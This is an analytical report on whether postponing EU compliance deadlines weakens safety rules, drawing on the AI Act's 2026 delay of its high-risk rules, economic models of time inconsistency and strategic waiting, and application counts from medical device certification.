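# Do postponed compliance deadlines weaken safety regulation? The EU record and the AI Act

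## What a postponed deadline is and how the AI Act's dates moved

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties cover high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software or the AI in a surgical robot, and were due to start binding companies in August 2026 and August 2027. In July 2026, days before the first of those dates, the EU postponed the first by 16 months and the second by 12.

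The EU has postponed compliance deadlines before, including those for medical devices, card payments, diesel cars and polluted rivers. Defenders of a postponement usually argue that companies and authorities need the time, and that a rule can't protect people if nobody is able to follow it. Critics expect the first delay to lead to a second, the rule to be weakened before it applies, and people to be harmed in the meantime. The earlier cases provide some evidence on who is right. Understanding that evidence requires a few legal terms, because "delay" covers several arrangements that put quite different pressure on a company.

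### How an EU law comes to bind

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, amend and adopt it. A regulation, such as the AI Act, binds people in every member state directly, without the need for a national law. It enters into force some days after the EU's Official Journal publishes it, but companies often don't have to do anything new until the date of application, when its duties become binding. Lawmakers often set that date years later, or set several. The AI Act's first bans, on practices such as social scoring, applied from 2 February 2025, and most of its other rules from 2 August 2026.

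Others besides companies need the time in between. Like EU product safety law, the AI Act states requirements in broad terms and leaves the engineering to others. High-risk AI systems have to meet requirements on data governance, documentation, human oversight and robustness, but the Act doesn't specify, for example, how robust exam-scoring software has to be.

Harmonised standards are supposed to settle that. The Commission requests them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Official Journal has published the reference to a standard, a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume it satisfies the matching legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise. Following a standard is voluntary. A company without one can still comply, but it has to work out for itself what the requirement means and defend its reading to an authority that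 may disagree. If standards don't arrive, the Commission can write common specifications to use instead.

Before selling an AI system, a provider (the AI Act's word for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must show that the system meets the requirements, through a procedure called a conformity assessment. Sometimes the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. In other cases an outside examiner, called a notified body, has to do it. Notified bodies also need a good deal of preparation. Each government first names an authority to vet them. They then apply to that authority, which examines them, and they may issue certificates only once designated.

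A company's readiness on the date of application depends on a series of tasks that others must finish first. When companies miss a date, part of the fault may lie with those others, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much.

### The two high-risk routes and the chapter on models

An AI system can count as high-risk in two ways. One is by its use. Annex III of the Act lists particular uses in sensitive areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Providers of most of these systems assess conformity themselves. At present, only biometric systems, such as remote facial identification, can need assessment by a notified body.

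An AI system can also be high-risk under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, which cover medical devices, lifts and toys, among others. It is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product under one of those laws, or is such a product itself, and if that law requires an outside conformity assessment. That assessment then also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let makers that follow harmonised standards choose a procedure without a notified body, and lawmakers have confirmed that makers of products containing high-risk AI can still do so. If an AI standard is missing, a maker can therefore lose access to the easier procedure as well as the presumption of conformity.

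A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, and classifies them by capability rather than by use. Its dates did not change in 2026.

### Kinds of extra time

The EU's July 2026 change was a postponement because lawmakers moved a date of application after telling companies the original one. Every company gets the extra time, including those that have done nothing to prepare.

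A conditional extension gives extra time only to companies that meet certain requirements. In 2023 the EU gave makers of older medical devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get certificates under its new device law, but only if they applied to a notified body by May 2024. On paper, a maker that missed the application deadline lost the extra years.

During an enforcement grace period, a duty already applies but regulators cannot yet punish breaches. For example, providers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

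Grandfathering exempts products that are already on the market when a rule starts to apply. A high-risk AI system put on sale before the date of application is exempt from the high-risk rules as long as nobody significantly changes its design, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption covers the type and model, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the date may keep selling identical ones. Because the cut-off is the date of application, postponing that date lets more systems qualify for the exemption.

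A transition period resembles grandfathering, which exempts existing products from a new rule, except that the exemption ends on a set date. For example, providers of generative AI systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start adding machine-readable marks that identify the systems' output as AI-generated.

The official texts do not distinguish between these terms. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending law that moved the dates, uses "grace period" for what this report calls grandfathering. The distinction matters because companies have reason to launch early if they expect an exemption, but to apply early if they face a conditional extension.

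### The old dates and the new

| Rules | Original date | Date since July 2026 | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk systems by use (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk systems in products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content, systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
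| At least one regulatory sandbox (a supervised test environment) per member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 12 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged | none |

The shift for Annex III is sometimes given as 17 months; the calendar makes it 16.

### From floating dates to fixed ones

The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came out of a wider campaign to lighten EU rules. In November 2024 the heads of government called for a "simplification revolution", and in February 2025 the Commission began proposing packages of amendments, each called an omnibus because it changes several laws at once. *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council of the EU's announcement of the new law, reports ten of these packages, on subjects from agriculture to defence. The AI amendments were in the seventh.

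They also had a separate cause, which was that the standards bodies and several governments were late with their preparations. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the high-risk standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Several governments were also late in naming the authorities that would supervise the rules and in designating conformity assessment bodies.

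On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of harmonised standards, common specifications or Commission guidelines, rather than simply setting a new date. The rules would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission decided that this support was adequate, and to Annex I systems twelve months after the decision. If the Commission made no such decision, the rules would apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027 and to Annex I systems on 2 August 2028.

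The length of the delay depended on the standards bodies' progress and the Commission's own judgement of it. This resembles a conditional extension but is not one, because companies did not have to do anything to get the extra time.

The legislators kept the two outer dates and dropped the mechanism. The Council chose fixed dates in its negotiating position of 13 March 2026 (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*), and the Parliament's committees did the same five days later. The full Parliament backed them on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Its press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, gave predictability and legal certainty as the reasons.

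That argument has some merit, since under the Commission's version a provider of hiring software could have learned of its deadline only six months ahead. But fixed dates have a drawback that the press release left out. With floating dates, the rules could have started before the outer limits but never after them. If the Commission had found the support adequate in January 2027, for example, the Annex III rules would have applied that July. With fixed dates, the rules can't start early. Their start also no longer depends on the standards, so if the standards are late again, the rules will start without them or somebody will have to propose another postponement.

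Business groups disagreed on this point. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the Parliament, describes their positions. The technology industry association CCIA Europe asked for the two fixed dates. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the dates to depend on standards and guidance, and the telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards were in place. NGOs and many citizens who answered the Commission's consultation saw no need to change the timeline.

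According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), negotiators for the two institutions reached agreement on 7 May 2026. The Parliament gave final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, far more than in March.

The Council approved the law on 29 June 2026, according to the European Parliament and Council's text in the Official Journal. The research service's timeline lists 29 May as the date both institutions adopted it, but the Official Journal is the better authority, and its date also fits the Parliament's vote two weeks earlier. The presidents of the two institutions signed the law on 8 July, and the Official Journal published it on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, 2026), six days before the old Annex III date.

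The European Parliament and Council gave their reasons in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law. They said that standards, common specifications, guidance and the national authorities were late, and that keeping to 2 August 2026 would have risked significantly higher compliance costs. They added that the Commission should have the supporting measures in place in good time, "to avoid further delays". The delays they described were all by public authorities and standards bodies. They did not argue that companies had been slow, or discuss whether companies would have been ready if the standards had been available.

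The Commission had estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It published no impact assessment, the study of options and consequences that normally comes with an important proposal, saying that the amendments were technical and left "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". As Niestadt pointed out, the Commission's own guidelines require an impact assessment whenever there is a choice between alternatives. There was a choice between floating and fixed dates, and the legislators later made it differently, which is hard to square with the Commission's reason.

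The European Commission also reasoned that its proposal would not change the AI Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it changed neither which systems are regulated nor the requirements on them. This assumes that a rule protects people just as much no matter when it takes effect. If a faulty credit-scoring system turns someone down in the spring of 2027, that person has the protection of older laws on discrimination and personal data, but not whatever the AI Act would have added.

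The final law changed more than dates. It stopped the high-risk rules from applying directly to machinery and required the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, to apply by August 2028. It narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger someone. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff know enough about AI, only to take measures that support such knowledge. But the legislators also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. They rejected the Commission's plan to drop the public registration of systems whose providers judge them not to be high-risk after all, and kept a simplified version.

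### What "weaken" could mean

Whether a postponement weakens a rule depends on what one looks at. Four questions can be put to every case, old or new:

1. Are companies readier at the new date than they were at the old one?
2. Does the new date hold, or does another postponement follow?
3. Does the content of the rule shrink, through exemptions, narrower definitions or softer duties?
4. What harm occurs in the gap, between the old date and the new, that the rule would have prevented?

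None of these tests can cleanly isolate the effect of a delay, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. For the AI Act, there is no comparison case in which the high-risk rules applied on 2 August 2026.

If more products have certificates at the new deadline than at the old one, that proves little about whether the delay improved readiness, because some would have been certified over that time anyway. The useful comparison is with how many would have had certificates if the deadline had not moved, and a firm deadline can itself make companies hurry. A low count is also hard to interpret. Companies may have slowed down because they expected another delay, or they may have been waiting for notified bodies that had no capacity.

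The public record shows whether the new date holds, but not why. If standards are missing at both the original and the new date, their absence may explain both postponements, and the first need not have contributed to the second. Comparing postponed laws with laws whose dates held is of limited help, because legislators do not choose at random which laws to postpone. They presumably choose laws already in difficulty, which would probably have fared worse anyway.

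Changes to a law's content can be listed because they appear in the legal text. But the AI Act's changes came in the same law as its first postponement, during a campaign to simplify EU rules of all kinds, so it would be odd to call them a result of the delay. A more plausible worry is that reopening a law to move its dates gives people with other complaints a chance to raise them. Reducing what a rule covers also doesn't always weaken protection. If the machinery law ends up with equivalent requirements, workers next to an AI-controlled press lose no protection from the move.

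The harm done between the original deadline and the postponed one matters most and is the hardest to measure. Researchers can at least try to estimate it where the regulated activity produces data, as with exhaust gases and card fraud. But a job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly screens out will often never find out, and no register counts such people. Even with a count, researchers would need to know how much of the harm the rule would have prevented if it had started on time, when there were no standards and some national authorities were not yet set up. It might have prevented rather little in the first months.

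The answers to the four tests can also conflict. Sixteen more months may leave providers of hiring software better prepared but also cause some applicants to miss out on a job, and the tests include no way to weigh one effect against the other.

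## What economic theory predicts when companies expect a delay

A company has to start preparing for a rule long before it applies, so it has to guess whether the deadline will be postponed. Economists have studied such guesses since the 1970s, mostly in relation to inflation, flood defences and car exhausts. Their models differ on whether postponing a deadline does harm, largely because they rest on different assumptions about why companies are unprepared. Companies may be counting on a postponement, waiting sensibly for unclear rules to be clarified, or held up by someone else's delay.

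### Promises a government would rather not keep

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. Suppose it is best for society if nobody builds houses there, but once houses exist, it is best to protect them with dams and levees. Even if the government announces that it will never build dams or levees, people will build houses anyway, because they expect it to protect the houses once they are there.

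Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan today includes a step that will no longer be best when the time comes to take it. This is the central point of the 1977 article, according to the background paper for the 2004 Nobel Prize, which the article's authors shared.

The formal argument needs only two periods. Write x₁ and x₂ for what companies do in each period, π₁ and π₂ for what the government does, and S for the welfare of society, which depends on all four. Companies choose x₁ with an eye to the π₂ they expect. For a compliance deadline, x₁ would be how much companies prepare and π₂ how strictly the government holds to the date. A government that decides afresh in the second period takes x₁ as given and picks the π₂ at which

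∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

The best plan, chosen at the outset, has an extra term:

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂x₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁] = 0.

The extra term is the effect of expected later policy on companies' earlier behaviour. By the second period that behaviour has already happened, so a government deciding afresh has no reason to take this effect into account. The two conditions give the same policy only if companies ignore the future when they choose x₁ or if their choice doesn't affect society. Neither is likely for a safety rule that companies need years to prepare for.

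Kydland and Prescott stressed that this does not depend on policymakers being "stupid or evil". The policymakers in their model share society's goals and consider the whole future. They suggested making policy rules simple and slow to change except in emergencies, for instance by having Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only two years later. With a two-year delay, a law adopted in the summer of 2026 could not have moved a deadline in August 2026. The EU's procedure is faster than that, and the AI Act amendments took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. The exception for emergencies might also have allowed the change, because a deadline that arrives before its standards are ready looks much like an emergency.

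Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, applied the idea to a problem much closer to a compliance deadline. Kleit, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, had fuel-economy rules in mind. In 1975 Congress set standards for cars from 1978 onwards. Carmakers petitioned for relief in 1984 and 1985, and the government granted it only as the model years it covered were beginning, when it was too late to redesign the cars. Without relief, manufacturers would have had to comply by restricting which cars they sold, which would have cost more.

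In Kleit's model, a company invests in meeting a standard, learns whether the government will relax it, and then has to close any remaining gap by more expensive means. The company goes through this sequence twice. An enforcement agency always wants to keep the standard. The head of government would relax it if companies had done too little, but may lack the power to overrule the agency. The company knows only the probability that the head of government has this power.

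The company does best either to invest enough to meet the standard or to miss it by a wide margin, because the government would still enforce after a near miss. In Kleit's calculations, companies comply only if the probability that the head of government can intervene is below a cut-off, which ranges from about 0.15 to 0.55. The cut-off falls when the government cares less about the future, as it might just before an election. Raising the cost of late compliance also lowers the cut-off, at least at first. The company then has more to lose by being unprepared, but the government is also more reluctant to enforce, and the second effect is larger.

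Kleit concluded that a government may need to be less "reasonable" to make people believe it. But he also noticed that the simplest version of the argument predicts too little compliance. If governments always gave way to unprepared industries, nobody would prepare, yet American carmakers did eventually install pollution controls in the 1970s, after complaints and some delay. In his model, the rule can still work because companies are uncertain whether relief will come.

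### Making a standard look out of reach

Regulators often have to ask the companies they regulate whether a standard is achievable. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) models this problem for American limits on car exhaust. According to the summary in *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006), the industry in the model decides jointly how much to invest, while the regulator can't commit to a standard and doesn't fully know what the industry can do. The industry then has a reason to invest too little, because if its cars fall short, the regulator can't easily tell whether the cause was a hard engineering problem or a lack of effort.

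Gersbach and Glazer's *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* describes a similar tactic, in which companies refuse to invest so that the government has to drop the rule. The paper finds that tradable pollution permits can overcome this tactic, but an emissions tax may not. The AI Act has no equivalent of a permit that a well-prepared company could sell to a badly prepared one.

Some real cases look like this, though motives are hard to establish. Puller mentions analysts' claims that carmakers' stalling delayed American emission standards by several years in the 1970s. California adopted a requirement for zero-emission vehicles in 1990, then rolled back the schedule several times because few such vehicles were commercially feasible. The rollbacks could reflect deliberate under-investment or batteries that weren't good enough yet.

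The argument assumes that the industry acts as one, and Puller's own contribution was to drop that assumption. In his model, companies develop cleaner technology, the regulator sees the results and adjusts the standard, and the companies then compete for customers. Innovation has a drawback for the innovator, since it encourages the regulator to tighten the standard. But a tighter standard also raises rivals' costs, and a company that can comply cheaply may gain more from this than it loses.

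Puller solved the model numerically for one company and for two. A monopolist facing a regulator who could revise the standard did not innovate, and society got 83% of the possible gain from regulation, compared with 98% if the regulator could commit in advance. With two competing companies, society got 99% without commitment and 100% with it. Neither company could profit by holding back, because the other could then innovate and win a stricter standard. In some cases where one company's compliance costs were moderately higher than the other's, the lack of commitment led to more innovation.

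Puller's examples include the appliance maker Whirlpool, which invested in efficient refrigerators and lobbied for stricter efficiency rules. The chemical company DuPont spent more than $400 million on replacements for ozone-destroying chemicals and supported an international phase-out that its smaller competitors were poorly placed to survive.

A well-prepared provider of hiring or credit-scoring software may have reason to defend the original deadline, because it competes with other providers. In Puller's model, imitation and the regulator's concern for competition make such behaviour less likely. When at least 80% of a company's innovation spilled over to its rival, neither company innovated. Compliance know-how may also spread quite easily, particularly once a harmonised standard sets out what companies should do. If strict rules would drive a lagging company out of the market, the regulator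 may choose weaker ones, which benefits the whole industry. Puller did not try to generalise the results, which are sensitive to the assumed costs and demand.

Later models also give mixed results. Du, Huang and colleagues (2024) find that some companies delay green technology to resist stricter rules, while others adopt it early to get ahead of competitors. Carnegie Mellon University's *Considering How Many Firms Can Meet Pollutant Standards Can Spur Green Tech* (2020) describes a model in which a stricter standard becomes more likely as more companies can meet it, which can encourage the development of new technology. Knowing that regulators consider readiness before deciding is therefore not enough to predict whether companies will delay or adopt early.

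### When waiting is sensible

A company may also wait because it doesn't yet know what to build. This is the best economic case for a delay, and it involves no bad faith. The standard reference is a 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, but an earlier paper by one of them has a simpler example.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now has an expected value of $1,100 − $800 = $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected value of $386 in today's money. The option to wait is therefore worth $86, because the company can avoid spending $800 on the factory if the price falls.

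The result holds only if the company cannot recover its money and can postpone the decision. The OECD adds that waiting must bring new information. The size of the investment also matters. Pindyck calculates that if the factory cost less than $642, the company should build at once, because a year's lost sales would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price.

Preparing for the high-risk rules without standards has some of these features. A provider that designs its testing and documentation around its own reading of "robustness" may have to redo the work when the standard appears, and it can't recover what it spent the first time. But this justifies postponing only the work that depends on the missing details. Listing the AI systems a company sells, or tracing the sources of their training data, is comparatively cheap and will probably be useful whatever the standard requires.

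Unlike uncertainty about a rule's content, uncertainty about its date is created by lawmakers themselves. *Wait and see investment options under policy uncertainty* (Stokey, 2016) proved in a model of tax reform that uncertainty about a coming policy leads companies to delay investment, even when they don't know exactly when the policy will arrive, as long as it isn't too remote. Proposing to postpone a deadline could immediately have the same effect, whether or not the proposal becomes law.

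Pindyck argued that governments that want companies to invest may do better with stable and credible policies than with tax incentives. He described how economic reforms in developing countries can fail because companies doubt them and don't invest. He also acknowledged that economists had hardly tested how large these effects are.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers combines these arguments. Preparing now costs a company 100. If it waits and the deadline holds, it has to rush, hire expensive consultants and perhaps stop selling for a while, at a total cost of 110. If it waits and the deadline moves, it can do the work later, without rushing, for 85.

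Let p be the probability of a postponement. The expected cost of waiting is then

85p + 110(1 − p) = 110 − 25p,

which is less than 100 when p is above 0.4. The company doesn't need to think a postponement likely. A 45% chance is enough to make waiting the cheaper choice.

Suppose p depends on the share of companies that wait. If everyone prepares, lawmakers have little reason to move the date, and p is 0.1. If nobody does, enforcing the rule would empty the market, and p is 0.9. Between these extremes, p rises in proportion to the share that waits. When companies expect a quarter of the market to wait, p is 0.3 and each finds it cheaper to prepare. All of them do, and lawmakers can keep the date. When companies expect five-eighths to wait, p is 0.6 and each finds it cheaper to wait. Nobody is ready, and lawmakers are more or less forced to postpone.

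| Share expected to wait | Probability of postponement | Cost of preparing | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of waiting if only companies that took early steps get relief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.1 | 100 | 107.5 | 110 |
| 25% | 0.3 | 100 | 102.5 | 110 |
| 37.5% | 0.4 | 100 | 100 | 110 |
| 62.5% | 0.6 | 100 | 95 | 110 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 100 | 87.5 | 110 |

The same companies, facing the same costs and the same law, can reach either outcome depending on what they expect, and their expectations turn out to be right in both cases. Near the tipping point of 37.5%, a rumour or a minister's remark might be enough to move the market from one outcome to the other.

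*Correct (and misleading) arguments for using market based pollution control policies* (Karp 2008) derives this pattern formally. In the paper's model, many small, identical companies decide whether to buy equipment that makes cutting emissions cheaper, and the regulator then gives each of them the same emissions limit. If more companies invest, the regulator will choose a stricter limit, which makes it more worthwhile to have invested. In general there are two possible outcomes, one in which all companies invest and one in which none do. To a single company this looks like uncertainty about the regulator, but it is really uncertainty about what other companies will do.

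No company in Karp's model is large enough to influence the regulator, and none tries to. An unprepared market is therefore weak evidence that companies planned to obstruct a rule. If each company in the model has slightly different private information about market conditions, only one outcome is possible, and it is the one a benevolent planner would have chosen under the same kind of limit. It is unclear whether this result applies to compliance deadlines, since Karp's regulator adjusts how strict the rule is and doesn't move its date.

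Economists have found the same effect among banks. Acharya and Yorulmazer call it "too many to fail": when one bank fails, healthy ones can buy it, but when many fail together, the regulator has to rescue some of them, so banks have a reason to take the same risks. The incentive is strongest for small banks, which could not expect a rescue if they failed alone. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, add that a rescue makes the next crisis more likely. Similarly, each postponement of a deadline would raise the p that companies use for the next deadline.

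Under a conditional extension, such as the one for older medical devices, a company that waits pays 110 whether or not the date moves. Preparing costs 100, so every company prepares regardless of what it thinks the others will do, and the bad outcome no longer occurs in the example.

This works only if companies believe the government will enforce the condition, and a government that would give in on the date may give in on the condition too. If companies put the chance of that above 0.4, they will wait, as before. Still, refusing relief should be easier when only a few companies have missed the condition than when the whole market has.

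Unclear rules weaken the condition in another way. Suppose a company that prepares now has a probability q of having to spend 30 more when the standard appears, while a company that waits avoids this expense. Preparing now then costs 100 + 30q. At q = 0.2 the cost is 106, and a company waits once p is above 0.16. At q = 0.5 it is 115, which is more than the 110 that waiting costs even if the date is certain to hold. Threatening to enforce the date will not make this company prepare early unless the penalty for being late goes up. Publishing the standard would make it prepare early at no cost to the company.

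### When a company's effort cannot help

All of this assumes that a company that tries to comply will succeed. A company that needs a certificate may fail if there are too few notified bodies. Suppose 100 manufacturers have three years to get certified and the notified bodies can issue only 40 certificates in that time. Then 60 manufacturers will miss the deadline however hard they work. Enforcing the date would take their products off the market without making any of them safer, and could hurt people who rely on them. The arguments about credibility have little force against a postponement in this case, because it wouldn't reward companies for failing to try.

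Postponing the deadline doesn't remove the bottleneck either. If capacity stays the same, three more years will produce another 40 certificates, and the 20 manufacturers still without one will have a good case for another postponement. Repeated delays can therefore result from an unresolved bottleneck, even if no company put off complying in the hope of a delay.

But waiting can produce what looks like a bottleneck. Suppose instead that the notified bodies can handle 40 applications a year, or 120 in three years, which is enough for all 100 manufacturers. If every manufacturer waits until the final year, 40 will again have certificates on deadline day and 60 will not. Only the dates of the applications distinguish the two cases. The notified bodies might also respond to expectations, because they have to recruit and train assessors before the fees come in and have less reason to do so if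 they doubt the deadline.

It makes sense to base a conditional extension on having applied for a certificate rather than having received one, because manufacturers control when they apply but not how long the queue is.

Missing standards are a harder case, because companies have no queue to join. A deadline that depends on the standards has an advantage here. Kydland and Prescott had no objection to policies that vary with circumstances, provided the government decides in advance how they will vary. The Commission's proposal for floating dates was partly a rule of that kind, and companies needn't conclude from a delay under such a rule that deadlines are negotiable. But the proposal would have left the Commission some discretion, because the Commission itself would have judged readiness.

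### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations for an unprepared market lead to different expectations about what companies do before and after a date moves.

| Evidence | Companies expect relief | Companies need clearer rules | Certifiers are the bottleneck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applications before the original date | Few, even where rules are clear and certifiers have room | Few until standards or guidance appear, then many | Many, with long queues |
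| Companies that miss the date | Far from ready | Ready except for work that depends on the missing details | Ready, or waiting for an assessment |
| After a postponement for everyone | Applications stay low until the new date is near | Applications follow the publication of standards | Certificates rise only as fast as capacity |
| After a conditional extension | Applications jump just before the cut-off | Little response while rules stay unclear | Longer queues, but few extra certificates at first |
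| Another postponement | More likely after the first | Unlikely once the rules are clear | Likely if capacity has not grown |

Real cases will usually involve more than one of these explanations. A jump in applications before a cut-off would be fairly good evidence that companies could have applied sooner, but some may have needed that long. Another postponement would be the least useful evidence for telling the explanations apart, because two of them predict it and the other allows it if the standards are late again.

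The worked example also omits factors that could move the threshold of 0.4 considerably. If a postponement lets a company exempt more of its products through grandfathering, waiting might cost 60 instead of 85 when the date moves, and the company would then wait at any p above 0.2. An enforcement grace period also lowers the threshold, because it reduces the cost of being unprepared when the date holds. Customer pressure raises it, because suppliers to a hospital or bank that insists on compliant software have a reason to prepare even if the deadline is postponed.

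Most of the models also assume a government that wants what is best for society and gives way only because holding firm has become worse. They explain little about regulatory capture, in which the government gives way because of the industry's influence. The example leaves out harm to anyone outside the companies, so it counts the 15 that a company saves when the date moves as a pure gain.

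## Medical device certification counts after repeated extensions

Medical devices offer the best chance to check these predictions because they have the longest series of figures on an EU safety deadline that moved. Since 2021, notified bodies have reported how many applications they have received and how many certificates they have issued. These figures show quite clearly that manufacturers hurried to meet a cut-off date, but they are much weaker evidence of whether patients gained from the extra time.

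### Why the EU wrote the rules, and how often it moved them

By late 2011 it had emerged that the company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had for several years filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade silicone its notified body had approved. The implants harmed thousands of women around the world. Some metal hip joints and surgical meshes also proved unsafe. The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation of Regulation (EU)2017/745 on Medical Devices* (2025) traces these cases to thin clinical evidence, weak oversight of notified bodies and poor reporting by manufacturers after products went on sale.

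In 2017 the EU replaced its 1990s medical device directives with two regulations. The Medical Device Regulation covers products from contact lenses to pacemakers, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers tests on samples such as blood. Both require more clinical evidence and put notified bodies under stricter supervision. Manufacturers with certificates under the old directives have to get new ones, and many makers of diagnostic tests need a notified body for the first time. They can keep selling their older products, known as legacy devices, during a transition period.

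Lawmakers have changed the dates four times.

| Published | Law | What moved | New date | Did manufacturers have to apply by a set date? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2020 | Medical devices | Date of application, from 26 May 2020 | 26 May 2021 | No |
| January 2022 | Diagnostics | End of transition | May 2025 (high risk) to May 2027 (lower risk) | No |
| March 2023 | Medical devices | End of transition, from 26 May 2024 | December 2027 (higher risk) or December 2028 | Yes |
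| July 2024 | Diagnostics | End of transition, from 2025–2027 | December 2027 to December 2029, by risk | Yes |

The first change came a month before the rules were due to start, when hospitals and authorities were busy with the pandemic. The other three mainly gave legacy devices more time, though the 2022 law also delayed some rules for tests that health institutions make for their own use. New devices have had to meet the device regulation since May 2021 and the diagnostics regulation since May 2022. But a breast implant with an old certificate can stay on sale until December 2027, sixteen years after the scandal, if its maker has met the conditions.

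The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) gives the reasons for the 2023 extension. By October 2022, notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates under the new regulation. Under the old directives, 21,376 certificates were due to expire by 26 May 2024, about 17,000 of them in the last five months of that period. The Commission blamed too little capacity at notified bodies and insufficient preparation by many manufacturers. It published no dedicated impact assessment, citing urgency.

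The same proposal left the transition dates for diagnostics alone. Eighteen months later the EU moved those as well, for the second time.

### The rush to apply before May 2024

To qualify for the 2023 extension, manufacturers had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with one by 26 September. If they had been putting off applications they could have made earlier, the number of applications should jump just before the May deadline.

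New applications under the device regulation more than doubled in the four months to the end of June 2024, then fell sharply. The cumulative total rose by 5,563, from 20,424 at the end of February to 25,987 at the end of June, compared with a rise of 2,578 in the previous four months. In the next two four-month periods it rose by 2,050 and then 452. The figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Survey results of the 20th NB survey (MDR/IVDR)* (2026), which all 53 notified bodies answered. The survey is part of a study that the institute leads for the Commission.

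The institute's separate two-monthly count gives more precise timing. Notified bodies received about 1,300 applications in January and February 2024, 2,800 in March and April, 2,900 in May and June, and 800 in July and August. New contracts also fell after their own cut-off, with 1,334 more in September and October 2024 and 444 more in November and December.

Between March and June 2024, notified bodies received about 3,100 more applications than the roughly 2,700 they would have received at the earlier pace. The cut-off is the obvious explanation. Missing guidance and a queue at the notified bodies do not easily explain the increase, since neither changed suddenly that spring. Many of these manufacturers could presumably have applied sooner.

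Many applications arrived incomplete, though. The institute also asks notified bodies what share of submissions arrive with all the required documents. In February 2024, 17 of the 43 bodies that answered said that less than a quarter did. In June 2024, 23 of 49 said so, and a year later 14 of 50. Some manufacturers seem to have submitted incomplete applications to secure the extension and completed them afterwards.

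The diagnostics law provides a second, weaker piece of evidence. Applications for the riskiest tests, such as those that screen blood for HIV, were due in May 2025. They rose by 186 in the four months to June 2025, compared with 107 in the four months before and 146 in the four months after. The numbers are small, and the jump is much less striking than the one for devices.

### A jump in 2025 that is probably a matter of counting

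In the same survey, the total number of device applications also jumped by 4,431 in the four months to June 2025, nearly as much as before the 2024 cut-off. This second jump is harder to explain because no deadline for devices fell in that period. In the following four months the total rose by only 187.

The institute offers no explanation, but its other figures suggest one. Most notified bodies report applications by type of assessment procedure, and the institute adds these up to get the headline total. For the few bodies that can't give a full breakdown, it adds their totals from the two-monthly survey.

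| Four months to the end of | Rise in headline total | Rise in applications assigned to a procedure | Rise in two-monthly survey | Rise in certificates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | 2,578 | 2,254 | 2,763 | 1,379 |
| June 2024 | 5,563 | 5,176 | 5,793 | 1,922 |
| October 2024 | 2,050 | 2,129 | 2,015 | 1,597 |
| February 2025 | 452 | 1,772 | 82* | 1,680 |
| June 2025 | 4,431 | 1,805 | 845 | 2,654 |
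| October 2025 | 187 | 2,592 | 2,425 | 2,676 |
| February 2026 | −209* | −209* | 38* | 503* |

\* At least one notified body changed its way of counting.

The spring 2024 rush appears in all three counts of applications, but the 2025 jump appears only in the headline total. Applications that notified bodies could assign to a procedure rose by 1,805, about as much as in the previous period. The rest of the jump comes from the unassigned remainder, which was 3,710 in October 2024, then 2,390, then 5,016, then 2,611. These swings most likely reflect how a few bodies filled in the form. If so, the very low figure for February 2025 is also a reporting artefact, and applications arrived at a fairly steady rate of 1,800 to 2,600 every four months from the cut-off until at least October 2025.

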